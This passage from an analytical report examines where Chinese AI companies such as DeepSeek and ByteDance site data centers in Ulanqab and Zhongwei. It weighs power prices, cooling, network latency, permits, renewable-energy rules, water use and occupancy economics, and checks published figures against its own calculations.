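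The price of electricity in Zhongwei may also depend on the site. Since May, four dedicated lines have carried power from a nearby solar farm to the city's data centers. 胡 and colleagues say this power costs 0.36 yuan and cuts a site's yearly power bill by 25% compared with the main grid, which would put grid power at about 0.48 yuan. 孙, however, gives 0.36 yuan as the price for data centers in general. If 胡 and colleagues are right, ByteDance's new companies could pay a third more than that unless they get a similar connection.

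The cold reduces the power a site needs. When the outside air is cold enough, an operator can use it to carry away the servers' heat and switch off the compressors, which use much of the electricity in a cooling system. VNET can do this in Ulanqab for nearly ten months a year.

In some data centers, cooling takes up to half a kilowatt-hour for each kilowatt-hour of computing, according to 新民一周's *“热”算力的“冷”朋友* (2026), which would mean a PUE of about 1.5. But new large sites routinely reach 1.3 or less even in warmer places, so a cold climate probably lowers PUE by only about 0.1. For a site with 1 GW of IT power, that saves 876 million kWh a year, or about 300 million yuan at Ulanqab's price. Zhongwei is 4.5 degrees warmer than Ulanqab, yet China Mobile's newest design there already has a PUE below 1.2. It cools the hottest chips with liquid, which can be warmer than the air in an ordinary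 server room, so the weather matters less.

Cheap land doesn't save much either. If power and cooling equipment makes up 70% of a building's cost, as it does for GDS, everything else comes to only about 6 billion yuan per gigawatt. The availability of land probably matters more than its price, because large campuses need a lot of it in one place. VNET has planned a cluster of about 73 hectares in Ulanqab, which would be hard to fit into Beijing or Shanghai.

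### The power bill

A site that draws 1 GW all year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 billion kWh. 投中网 puts the price of industrial power in eastern cities at 0.60–0.70 yuan per kWh.

| Price per kWh | Yearly bill | Extra cost compared with Ulanqab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 yuan (Ulanqab) | 3.07 billion yuan | – |
| 0.36 yuan (Zhongwei) | 3.15 billion yuan | 0.09 billion yuan |
| 0.60 yuan (eastern city, low) | 5.26 billion yuan | 2.19 billion yuan |
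| 0.70 yuan (eastern city, high) | 6.13 billion yuan | 3.07 billion yuan |

Ulanqab would therefore save 2.2–3.1 billion yuan a year at full load, or 1.3–2.5 billion at a more typical 60–80% of capacity.

Wang Zhaoyang, who manages data centers for Alibaba Cloud, gave Chen a much higher figure, saying that a data center in Ulanqab saves 5 billion yuan a year on electricity compared with one of the same scale in other cities. Chen didn't give the data center's size. At a price difference of 0.25–0.35 yuan per kWh, saving 5 billion yuan would take 14–20 billion kWh, so the site would have to draw 1.6–2.3 GW all year.

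No data center in Ulanqab is close to that size. The city's entire computing industry used 4.3 billion kWh in 2025, and Xinhua reports an estimate of 9 billion kWh for 2026. Caixin Global says Alibaba runs nearly half of the city's data centers. If Alibaba uses half of the 9 billion kWh, it would save roughly 1.1–1.6 billion yuan a year across all its data centers there. A single data center as large as Alibaba's 169 MW site in Zhangbei would save only about half a billion yuan a year.

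Caixin Global ties the 5 billion yuan to a 1 GW data center. For that to be right, the other city would have to charge about 0.92 yuan per kWh, well above the eastern price. *DeepSeek们下一场战争，在这座五线小城悄悄开打* (赵, 2026) compares Ulanqab with "the city next door", which makes such a large price gap even less likely.

The claim is almost right under the most generous assumptions. If 1 GW is the IT power, electricity in the other city costs 0.70 yuan per kWh, and the data center there has a PUE of 1.4 against 1.2 in Ulanqab, the saving is about 4.9 billion yuan. But someone may have confused the saving with the bill, since all the electricity for a 1 GW site in an eastern city would cost a little over 5 billion yuan.

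### Cheap power or available power

Even if the estimated saving of 2.2–3.1 billion yuan a year is correct, it is only 1.3–1.9% of the 160–170 billion yuan that a 1 GW site costs with its servers. Over five years, a plausible life for the servers, the saving adds up to 11–15 billion yuan, or 7–9% of that cost.

Getting power sooner can be worth more than getting it cheaply, because leaving 1 GW of servers idle wastes about 2.4 billion yuan a month, roughly as much as Ulanqab's cheap power saves in a year. If a company's chips have already arrived and it can connect them in Ulanqab six months earlier than in an eastern city, those six months are worth about as much as five years of cheaper electricity. By the same reasoning, a company with a data hall near Shanghai that already has power should probably use it despite the higher electricity bill.

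Wang called low prices the most decisive factor in Alibaba's choice of Ulanqab. But Wang also told Caixin Global that the industry's bottleneck had moved from processors to storage and then to power supply, which is a concern about availability rather than price. VNET presents its secured power as an advantage over other landlords. It plans to make most of its deliveries over the next year in Ulanqab, according to Statementdog's transcript of its August call.

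In Ningxia, the grid company builds ahead of demand so that data centers can connect as soon as they sign up, according to Ningxia Daily's *算电协同的宁夏解法* (2026). This may attract ByteDance more than the price does. However, the region's data centers had a peak load of only 467 MW by the end of August, so a single 1 GW site would roughly triple it. In September, workers were still building a substation near Zhongwei's data centers to supply the next ones, as Xinhua's *宁夏中卫：算电协同 绿色发展* (2026) shows.

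Ulanqab's power could run short too. A local official told Xinhua that the land around the main zone has room for about 10 GW of wind and solar, which could produce more than 30 billion kWh a year. That is an average of about 3.4 GW, a little over a quarter of the 12.5 GW of data centers that Goldman Sachs counts as running or planned in the city. The rest would need power from elsewhere on the grid.

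Cheap power matters more to companies that spend less on each unit of computing equipment. DeepSeek has reportedly ordered 160,000 Huawei chips, which would cost about 22 billion yuan and require a site that draws about 341 MW. At full load, Ulanqab's electricity price would save DeepSeek 0.7–1.0 billion yuan a year, or 3–5% of the price of the chips. The saving is about as much as DeepSeek would earn in a year at its 2026 pace, which makes it a serious reason to choose Ulanqab.

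Cheap electricity also matters to a developer that doesn't buy the chips. The solar company Jinko Power plans to spend 24.5 billion yuan on a computing center in Zhongwei with 1 GW of IT power, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026). That is close to what GDS pays for buildings, so the figure probably leaves out most of the servers. At Zhongwei's electricity price, the savings would equal the investment in 8 to 12 years.

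### The delay between the sites and their users

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel 1 km through optical fiber. A message and its reply therefore take at least:

2 × distance in km × 0.005 milliseconds

For the 350 km between Ulanqab and Beijing, this gives 3.5 milliseconds. The reported 4 milliseconds is plausible, because cables rarely take the shortest route and network equipment adds a little delay. 投中网 reports a measured one-way delay of 2.1 milliseconds on cables that run directly between the two cities.

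China Mobile's figure of 8 milliseconds from Zhongwei to Beijing can't be for the round trip, since light in fiber would need about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and back. It is probably the one-way delay, which would make the round trip 16 milliseconds. The 13 milliseconds it gives for Shanghai is probably one-way too. Zhongwei's delay is therefore about four times as long as Ulanqab's, although the published figures make it look only twice as long.

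The table gives an estimated delay from Ulanqab to Guangzhou, a large city in the far south, because no measured figure was available. The estimate uses a range of about 1.2 to 1.6 times the minimum delay, because the real delay to Beijing is about 1.2 times the minimum from Ulanqab and 1.6 times the minimum from Zhongwei.

| Route | Approximate distance | Minimum round trip | Likely round trip |
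|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab–Beijing | 350 km | 3.5 ms | 4 ms |
| Zhongwei–Beijing | 1,000 km | 10 ms | 16 ms |
| Zhongwei–Shanghai | 1,650 km | 16.5 ms | 26 ms |
| Ulanqab–Guangzhou | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 24–32 ms |
| Zhongwei–Guangzhou | 1,800 km | 18 ms | Under 40 ms |

The last figure comes from China Mobile's claim that data from anywhere in the country reaches Zhongwei in under 20 milliseconds.

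A language model is much slower than the network. In December, DeepSeek published figures for V4.1 Flash, one of its faster models, running on Huawei chips. Over two hours, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second, or one every 7 milliseconds, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A token is roughly a short word. The larger V4 Pro produces 78.1 tokens a second, or one every 13 milliseconds, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

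A network round trip from Beijing to Ulanqab takes less time than the faster model needs to generate one token. A round trip from Guangzhou takes as long as generating three or four. The user waits for the network only once per answer, because the model sends each token as soon as it is ready and later tokens arrive at the pace the model generates them.

For a user in Guangzhou who gets a 500-token answer from the faster model in Ulanqab, the network adds 32 milliseconds of delay. That makes the wait for the first token about 12% longer, but it is less than 1% of the roughly 3.9 seconds the full answer takes. For a user in Beijing, the network adds about 1% to the wait for the first token and 0.1% to the time for the full answer.

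DeepSeek's 277 milliseconds is a favorable figure because its system had already processed and stored most of the text in users' requests. Otherwise, the model would take longer to start responding, and network delay would be an even smaller share of the wait.

### Training in the west, inference in the east

The unnamed source in Ma's article thinks that training belongs in remote places and inference near users. Wang told Caixin Global much the same, and 胡 and colleagues call this the usual division of work between western and eastern China. VNET's Bayin campus, which handles training, also follows this pattern.

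TechNode reported that DeepSeek plans to use its Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia only for inference, which goes against this rule. The plan may have more to do with the chips than with the location, since DeepSeek has struggled to train on Huawei hardware. But it suggests that DeepSeek doesn't think Ulanqab is too far from its users.

Other companies already run inference in remote places. Wang told Chen that every chip in Alibaba's new Ulanqab data center was either training models or generating tokens, and generating tokens for users is inference. 孙 reported that companies train and run 13 large models in Zhongwei, but did not say how many of them serve users from there. Ordinary apps also use distant sites. 胡 and colleagues write that a food order placed in Hangzhou through Meituan has a one-in-three chance of using computing power in Zhongwei, about 2,000 km away.

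China Mobile estimates that its Zhongwei site can meet more than 95% of eastern demand for computing, but it rents out space there, so it has an incentive to give a high figure. It claims only that the site can do "some" AI inference. In September it moved computing tasks from two cities in Fujian province to Zhongwei within minutes, according to Economic Daily's *西部的风给东部企业“供智能”* (2026). The newspaper doesn't say what the tasks were, so they may not have involved users waiting for a reply.

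Some uses need a nearby data center. High-frequency traders compete over microseconds, and even 1 km of extra fiber adds five microseconds of delay. For a factory machine that needs a correction every 10 milliseconds, a reply from Zhongwei, which takes 26 milliseconds, is too slow. 胡 and colleagues also include self-driving cars, since a car at 100 km/h travels almost a meter in 32 milliseconds. Carmakers can, however, put the computer in the car and use the distant data center only for training. Wang says online games need nearby sites too, while China Mobile says Zhongwei can handle games. Both could be right, because a slow puzzle game can work with far more delay than a shooting game.

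Few of these uses involve chatbots. Speech and AI agents are harder to serve from a remote site, because people notice short pauses in conversation and an agent may call on a model and other computers hundreds of times to finish one task. If an agent in Guangzhou makes 100 calls to Ulanqab one after another, the network adds at most 3.2 seconds. But the model would take at least 28 seconds to start its 100 replies, so a faster model would help more than a closer data center. This could change if models became several times faster.

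The best argument for the rule is that a large training run needs a very large site, while inference can run in many smaller ones. Training needs a huge number of closely connected chips, and few places near the big cities have enough spare power for them. DeepSeek's order would fill about 20 of Huawei's largest systems, each needing about 14 MW, and DeepSeek could put each one in a different city to run inference. If eastern China has many small halls and the west has a few very large sites, it makes sense to save the large sites for training, even if the delay from distance barely affects inference. Spreading inference out would also protect users from a power failure or a broken cable at one remote campus.

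That argument works best for a company that already has eastern halls and does a lot of training on the same kind of chip, as Alibaba and ByteDance probably do. DeepSeek needs somewhere to put chips that it doesn't plan to train on. It would have to rent 20 small halls at eastern power prices to save its southern users about 30 milliseconds per answer.

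## How the state steers sites, power and water

Officials in Ulanqab and Zhongwei welcome data centers, but to build there, a company still needs permits from several levels of government and a connection from the grid company. National policy increasingly affects where it can get them.

### Permits and who grants them

| Step | What it involves | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Project registration | The company files its plans and budget | The local development and reform office |
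| Land | The company buys the right to use a plot, normally at a public auction or tender | The city or county government |
| Energy review | Officials check how much energy the site will use, and how efficiently | The provincial government, for a large site |
| Grid connection | Engineers check whether nearby lines and substations can carry the load | The state-owned grid company |
| Water | A site that draws groundwater from its own wells needs a permit | The water authorities |
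| Operating licence | A company that rents out space or sells cloud computing needs a telecommunications licence | The provincial telecoms regulator, or the national industry ministry if the company operates in several provinces |

A company that only runs its own models in its own building probably doesn't need an operating licence, but a landlord does.

Large projects now also need national approval before construction begins, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (The Star, 2026), a Bloomberg story based partly on research by BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research service. BloombergNEF sees the rule as an attempt to limit speculative or duplicate investment. The story doesn't give the size at which the rule applies, but it very likely covers a 1 GW site.

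Cities can add their own conditions. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智算中心建设导则（2025 年版）* (2025) requires companies to study the feasibility of an AI data center's site, size, technology and intended customers before building it.

The land right is often the easiest permit for outsiders to check. A company obtained the land right for an AI data center in Qingyang, Gansu province, on May 8, 2026. Four days later, Seetao's *Qingyang Western Intelligent Computing Center begins construction phase* (2026) reported that the project had entered construction.

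DeepSeek doesn't seem to have got that far by August. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) cites several unnamed sources who said that DeepSeek was talking to officials in Ulanqab, that neither side had committed to a data center, and that the company was renting a limited amount of computing equipment from local providers. A month later, The Star listed DeepSeek among the companies "erecting" giant data centers in the region, but only in passing and without any details of construction, so China Daily's more specific account is the better evidence. If that account is right, DeepSeek would have to complete every step in the table very quickly to open its own building by early 2028.

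ByteDance is further along in Datong, where the provincial government has approved its project. Inner Mongolia signed 12 computing projects worth 186 billion yuan in August, and ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, was among the companies involved, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Companies usually sign agreements with local governments before they get permits, so the signing doesn't show that ByteDance has any.

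### Where national policy sends data centers

On April 8, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and three other government bodies issued the main national document on AI and power, the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy*. The plan contains 29 tasks and aims to greatly improve the supply of clean power to computing by 2030, Xinhua reported. It sets no numerical target for that improvement.

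Under the plan, officials should jointly plan big renewable energy bases and computing hubs, and bring data centers and internet backbone connections to places rich in renewable power, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026). GMT8 Press reported separately that officials should also explore supplying data centers directly from nuclear power and hydrogen. These are mostly instructions to planners, and the rules that bind companies are in other documents.

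The hubs are part of East Data, West Compute, a program the government launched in 2022. Three of the eight hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the others are in Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. The hubs contain ten clusters, where the government wants most of the data centers. The program assigns urgent work to the eastern hubs, and storage and model training to the western ones. In September, Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reported that the government was adding three zones for coordinating computing with electricity.

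Ulanqab and Hohhot share a cluster called Horinger. In May 2026, the cluster had 291,000 of Inner Mongolia's 315,000 petaflops of computing capacity, or 92%, according to China Daily. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Zhongwei is the cluster for the Ningxia hub.

A 2024 government plan for greener data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, gives the hub clusters priority for new large data centers. If companies use less than half of the racks in a city's data centers that have been open for at least a year, officials should in principle stop planning large new ones there. Officials must also consider whether an area has enough power and water.

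These rules leave companies some freedom. ByteDance got approval to build in Datong, Shanxi, which is outside all eight hubs. The occupancy rule doesn't yet seem to block new projects in Ulanqab either. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the city had 720,000 finished racks in October, of which 460,000 (64%) were in operation. But if developers finished another 200,000 racks before tenants filled any of them, the share would fall to 50%. That could easily happen, given how many projects are planned but not yet built.

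The national plan may have done more to increase the size of the boom than to start it. Supporters credit the plan for the boom. Technology analyst Ma Jihua said the government drew up a plan and built the backbone of a computing network, and private companies followed with their own investment, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). But Huawei and Alibaba had both agreed to build in Ulanqab years before the program. More than half of the data center projects now planned in China are in the north and northwest, by BloombergNEF's count, though the cheap power and land there would have attracted many of them anyway.

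### The 80% rule and direct supply

New data centers at the hubs must get 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, up from 50% in 2021, according to chinapolicy's *the AI+ energy action plan*. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, notes that officials once asked companies to "strive" for 80% and now tell them to "ensure" it.

For a site that draws 1 GW all year, 80% of the electricity is about 7 billion kWh. Local officials expect new wind and solar farms around Ulanqab to produce roughly 3 billion kWh a year for each gigawatt installed, so the site would need about 2.3 GW of that capacity, which is a lot of land and equipment for a company like DeepSeek to organize.

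A company can also meet the rule by buying renewable power through the market or by buying green energy certificates. A certificate shows that someone generated a certain amount of renewable power, not that the data center used it, so a site can meet the rule and still run partly on coal power on a windless night. These options make the rule easier to meet but weaken its effect on emissions.

Direct supply is a stricter arrangement in which wind or solar farms send power to the customer through their own lines instead of the public grid, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026) explains. The national energy plan for 2026–2030, published in June, supports such connections for data centers, Pan and Baptista reported. July's renewable energy plan requires planners for the first time to consider new data centers and renewable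 projects together, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

The first large example is Zhongwei's 500 MW solar farm, according to Huanqiu's *算电协同成为业界关注热词* (2026). Solar farms in that part of China produce about a fifth of their maximum over a year, so this one supplies around 100 MW on average and nothing at night. A 1 GW data center would get about a tenth of its power from a farm that size and would need the grid for the rest.

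Western cities have a clear advantage in direct supply. Shanghai aims for 500 MW of generation for direct supply citywide by 2030, under its *上海市绿电直连有序发展工作方案* (2026). Zhongwei already has that much from one solar farm. But direct supply is still at an early stage everywhere. On October 30, Tan Hongjiang of the National Energy Administration said officials would study further policies and choose model projects, Eastmoney reported.

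### Can data centers use up surplus power?

The strongest argument for the state's planning is that western China has power it can't use. Damien Ma (2026) points out in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the biggest data center clusters are in regions where grid operators most often have to cut wind and solar output. Ma thinks the government wants data centers to use this surplus, partly because growing exports of solar panels have annoyed other countries. If the plan works, it will provide cheap power for AI companies and customers for solar farms.

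Some surplus wind and solar power is available for data centers. Wind farms delivered 94.3% of the power they could have produced in 2025, and solar farms 94.8%, according to Dagong Credit. Both figures were down about two percentage points from a year earlier.

Grids have a surplus only at certain times, typically on sunny or windy days when few customers need the power. A data center runs day and night, so it uses some of the surplus at noon but adds to the shortage after dark. The energy regulator hopes to solve this problem by adjusting when and where data centers do their work, according to a July brief in Yicai.

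Companies with expensive chips have little reason to cooperate by switching them off. At the brokers' prices used earlier, servers cost about 145,000 yuan per kilowatt they draw. Spread over five years, that is about 3.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.35 yuan for electricity in Ulanqab. A company that switches off its servers therefore loses more than nine times as much in idle equipment as it saves on electricity. Batteries and long-distance lines are more likely to solve the problem than pausing AI models.

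### What officials reportedly told the companies

Critics worry more about who controls the sites than about the power rules. The Information reported in *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers* that officials had told some of China's leading technology companies that the government would oversee their AI data centers and chips more actively. Officials wanted new data centers in specified places where they could see more of what happened inside them. Companies that built elsewhere would wait longer for licences. People close to Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu said the companies could face delays.

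Two people involved in the conversations gave this account, and neither the government nor the four companies appear to have publicly confirmed or denied it. The timing of the conversations is also uncertain. If they came before the national approval rule that BloombergNEF described, they may have been an early warning of it.

The account's claim about slower permits outside the hub clusters fits published policy well. The government has openly favored the clusters since 2022, and slowing permits elsewhere would be an easy way to enforce that preference. The published plans for power and sites include no obvious counterpart to the other claim, that officials wanted to see more of companies' operations. Officials could have wanted this, for example, to track scarce chips, check how much capacity companies really use, or gain more control over AI development.

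The state's pressure on siting probably makes Ulanqab and Zhongwei more attractive to ByteDance than a site outside the hubs. It could also favor renting, since a landlord with buildings in an approved cluster already has its permits. It may matter less to DeepSeek, which wants to be in Ulanqab anyway and has a state AI fund among its shareholders.

National approval can delay construction, but it could also stop a city from building data centers that nobody needs. The delay would be very expensive for a company whose chips have already arrived.

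### Rivals for the same power and land

One zone of Ulanqab has more than thirty data centers, according to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*. By the end of August, Ulanqab had agreements for 109 computing projects (People's Daily, *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms into an AI computing hub*, 2026).

The largest new rival is Envision, a Chinese renewable energy company. On August 6 it opened a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 GW and, it says, room for a million AI chips. The 2 GW probably includes later phases, with much less open so far. The building covers 120,000 square meters, so if it held all 2 GW, it would have about 20 times as much power per square meter as ByteDance's buildings in Datong, while Envision claims only up to ten times the computing output of a conventional data center.

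Envision would compete with DeepSeek and ByteDance for a grid connection, but it could then rent them computing power from its campus. According to China Daily, Envision is aiming the campus at leading technology companies that need large amounts of Chinese computing power, and DeepSeek and ByteDance are both obvious customers.

Zhipu, an AI company also known as Z.ai, competes with DeepSeek more directly. Beijing Daily's *DeepSeek，为何要招土木人才？* (2026) reported that Zhipu had started work on a data center of about 1 GW that will use only Chinese chips. The newspaper gave no source or location, but The Star places the data center in the north or northwest. Zhipu would need the same chips and the same kind of site as DeepSeek.

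Alibaba and Huawei have a head start. Alibaba runs nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers, and its chief executive said in May that it would spend far more on computing than the 380 billion yuan it had promised over three years. Huawei's campus near Hohhot has 170 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 351 MW in early 2028. Epoch also mentions a report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings, though Huawei hasn't confirmed this. Despite its experience, Huawei took 20 months from clearing the land to running its first building there.

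### Scarcity or just many applicants

None of this proves that power or land is scarce. No published account describes a queue for grid connections, a refused permit or rising prices in Ulanqab or Zhongwei. GDS says the government has become selective about power, but it hasn't named a project that officials turned down.

Ulanqab seems to have spare halls. If the racks in Zhang's figures are the 2.5-kilowatt "standard racks" that Chinese officials usually count, the 460,000 in operation come to 1.15 GW, close to Goldman Sachs' estimate of 1.2 GW running. The other 260,000 would be about 650 MW of finished capacity not yet in use. Some of it surely belongs to tenants who are moving in, and older halls may not suit dense AI racks. But with that much unused space, the city is at most short of suitable halls.

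But power use is rising fast. Data centers in Ulanqab used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That is an average of about 920 MW, which a single 1 GW site at full load would roughly double. VNET's Bayin campus is part of a 10 GW project, according to Epoch AI. The grid could fall behind even in a region with plenty of wind and sun. In some parts of China, building the grid connection already takes longer than building the data center, The Star reported.

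Forecasts of how much power China's data centers will need differ widely. The centers used 170 billion kWh in 2025, according to People's Daily's *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (2026). Tan said they would use 800 billion in 2030, while BloombergNEF expects 329 billion. If the state prepares for 800 billion kWh and BloombergNEF is right, companies should have no trouble finding power by then, at least in the west. Over the next two years, companies are more likely to be held back by the time it takes to build substations and get approvals.

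Scarcity is easier to see in the east. BloombergNEF expects high power costs and energy quotas to limit growth around Shanghai, though it still ranks the area as China's most competitive for data centers.

### Water in a dry region

Ulanqab has 484 cubic meters of water per person, less than a quarter of the national average, according to Huxiu's critical commentary *在乌兰察布，89个数据中心跟羊抢水喝* (2026). In June 2023, a drought left hundreds of thousands of farm animals short of water and nearly 10,000 people temporarily without any. One county, Shangdu, has closed 2,008 wells since 2020 to save about 20 million cubic meters of groundwater a year.

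How much a data center adds to this depends mainly on its cooling. Evaporative cooling removes heat cheaply but consumes the water. Alibaba reports that its data centers use 1.799 liters of water per kilowatt-hour with evaporative cooling and 0.205 with air cooling. The table applies both rates to several loads running all year.

| Load | IT power | Air cooling (million m³ a year) | Evaporative cooling (million m³ a year) |
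|---|---|---|---|
| VNET's Bayin campus | 221 MW | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek's reported chip order | 275 MW | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| All of Ulanqab's data centers, early 2026 | About 770 MW | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| A 1 GW site | 1,000 MW | 1.8 | 15.8 |

With evaporative cooling, a single 1 GW site could use nearly 80% of the water that Shangdu saved by closing its wells. With air cooling, it would use 9%. The first figure is probably too high for Ulanqab, where operators can cool with outside air for much of the year. Even a site that used 15.8 million cubic meters would take only about 2% of the city's total water, but pumping it all from one place could still lower the water level in nearby villages' wells.

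Outsiders can't tell which column is more accurate because the companies don't publish their water use in Ulanqab. Tencent reports a total of more than 12 million tonnes for 2025 but doesn't break it down by region. Huawei, which isn't listed on a stock exchange, publishes no comparable report, according to Huxiu. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw water vapor above cooling towers in satellite images of Huawei's campus near Hohhot, so Huawei evaporates at least some water there.

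The companies have publicly answered these worries mostly by talking about efficiency. Kuaishou reports that it built a pond in Ulanqab to collect rainwater. Alibaba lists drought as a long-term risk to itself, not to its neighbors, because drought could make its water supply less certain or more expensive.

The state's rules on electricity and water conflict. Officials reward data centers for using little electricity, and one of the cheapest ways to do that is evaporative cooling, which uses water. But the 2024 plan also calls for strict water standards for new projects. In March 2026, Inner Mongolia's water authorities, prosecutors and police began a campaign against illegal water use, including unapproved wells at industrial sites. Liquid-cooled AI racks could ease the conflict, because Ulanqab's cold air can carry away their heat without evaporation.

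Huxiu's commentary argues that Chinese law already gives local people priority for water. The legal article it quotes puts household use first but then lists farming and industry together, so a herder's drinking water clearly comes before a data center's cooling. It is less clear whether water for the herder's sheep also comes first.

CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) reported in November that data centers were replacing potato farms around Ulanqab and raising doubts about whether the water would last. *From potato farms to data centres* (Lee, 2026), a CNA video, shows them replacing grazing land too, while their construction creates new opportunities. A woman whose family sells 10-yuan lunches outside the building sites told Bloomberg that hundreds of workers come by every day. Many of those customers will leave when the buildings are finished, since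 a working data center needs far fewer people than a construction site.

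## Whether demand will fill the data centers

The strongest doubts in Yicai's August story came from an unnamed investor at a multinational private equity fund. The investor said many Chinese data centers still only rent out racks, which makes the business much like finance leasing. The landlord pays for land, power and equipment upfront and recovers the money slowly through rent. This works if a large customer signs a long lease. But landlords depend heavily on such customers, so they have little bargaining power and often wait a long time for payment.

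The investor added that the industry had already boomed between 2021 and 2023, and that some projects then turned out to be a bubble. A project without a stable large customer, or with too many new data centers nearby, can end up with low occupancy and take a long time to pay back its investment.

Landlords' accounts support part of this. GDS expects its revenue per square meter to fall, and its customers take about a year to move in and pay in full. Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who are much more optimistic about the industry, also say that developers compete heavily on price.

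### How occupancy affects payback

Payback is the time a data center takes to earn back what it cost:

payback in years = cost / (occupancy × yearly rent when full − fixed yearly costs)

At GDS's rate, a 10 MW data center costs 200 million yuan to build. Suppose tenants would pay 28 million yuan a year for the whole building, plus their electricity, and staff and upkeep cost 7 million a year no matter how many racks are in use. When full, the data center earns 21 million a year, close to GDS's usual return.

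| Occupancy | Yearly rent (million yuan) | Left after fixed costs (million yuan) | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.0 | 21.0 | 9.5 years |
| 80% | 22.4 | 15.4 | 13 years |
| 65% | 18.2 | 11.2 | 18 years |
| 50% | 14.0 | 7.0 | 29 years |
| 30% | 8.4 | 1.4 | 143 years |

Halving occupancy triples the payback period, because the fixed costs stay the same. At 50%, much of the power and cooling equipment would wear out before the landlord got its money back. The table also leaves out interest. If the landlord had borrowed 120 million yuan at 4%, it would owe 4.8 million yuan a year in interest, which it couldn't pay at 30% occupancy.

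At the end of September, customers were using 81.2% of GDS's space and 71% of VNET's wholesale capacity (797 of 1,127 MW), according to Sean. Both companies' fast growth lowers these rates, because every new hall opens nearly empty. GDS's chief financial officer expects its rate to drop into the 70s for this reason, although customers have already committed to 91.3% of the space under construction.

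### Earlier booms

The boom the investor described was mostly in ordinary data centers. A national plan for 2021–2023 called for 20% more racks each year and for operators to use more than 60% of them, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a critical article in The Strategist, published by an Australian defense think tank.

Companies and local governments then rushed into AI data centers. They announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, TechSpot reported. Many then stood idle, and owners tried to sell their chips but found few buyers. Many of the builders knew little about AI and wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans, according to AIwire (2025). Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the American research institute RAND Corporation, said they had built facilities unsuited to current needs.

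DeepSeek contributed to the slump. The owners had planned to rent chips to companies that wanted to train their own models, and TechSpot wrote that DeepSeek's emergence had disrupted that business. The likely reason is that fewer companies needed to train a model once they could use DeepSeek's for free.

### How empty are China's data centers?

A JPMorgan report cited an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centers may be idle. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) criticized the number in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) because it mixes ordinary data centers with AI ones. The article also lists five different things that people in the industry mean by "utilization":

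- the share of racks that have equipment in them
- the share of that equipment that stays switched on
- how hard the chips work while they are on
- how much of a training run is useful work and not waiting or recovery from faults
- how much of the computing someone pays for

A data center can score well on one of these and badly on another. The state-run Science and Technology Daily first described a frequently cited example, an AI data center in an unnamed western city. Fewer than half of its racks held servers, and those servers ran at less than 30% of their capacity, so the site was doing less than 15% of the work it could have done. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

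观察者网 and *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, both use this example. But the center was built for only about 1,000 chips, which would need roughly 1.5 MW. VNET's Bayin campus is nearly 150 times as big, so a country could have hundreds of idle centers like this one while its large campuses were full.

National figures have a similar problem. *全国500座智算中心* (刘, 2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, counted 3.8 billion chip-hours of AI computing available in 2025, of which 1.4 billion (36.8%) were used. But 3.8 billion chip-hours is only about 430,000 chips running all year, and Huawei alone is expected to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The count therefore probably leaves out many of the chips that the biggest companies run for themselves. Those chips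 are likely to be the busiest, since Alibaba's chief executive says that almost none of its cloud's AI chips are idle.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

Everlyn and colleagues reject the common view that China's data centers are empty. They surveyed more than 1,000 facilities building by building, recording when each one opened or is due to open. The estimate of ByteDance's share comes from the same survey. Beyond the 24 GW or more in service, they counted about 20 GW of projects with a delivery date and about 30 GW that companies have only announced. They project that the United States will have 56 GW by the end of 2026.

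Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Everlyn and colleagues say the market is hard to measure because its biggest tenant, ByteDance, is private, several large landlords have never been listed, and most documents are in Chinese. Analysts probably also use different units, such as standard racks or megawatts, and differ on whether they count finished buildings or planned ones.

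SemiAnalysis sells this data, so it has a reason to make other estimates look careless. It has less reason to exaggerate how full the buildings are, and it admits in the same article that "vacancy rates are high". It attributes this to Chinese landlords having originally built for many small tenants, whereas American landlords developed their businesses by serving a few huge customers. China therefore has too many data halls designed for small tenants and too few suited to AI.

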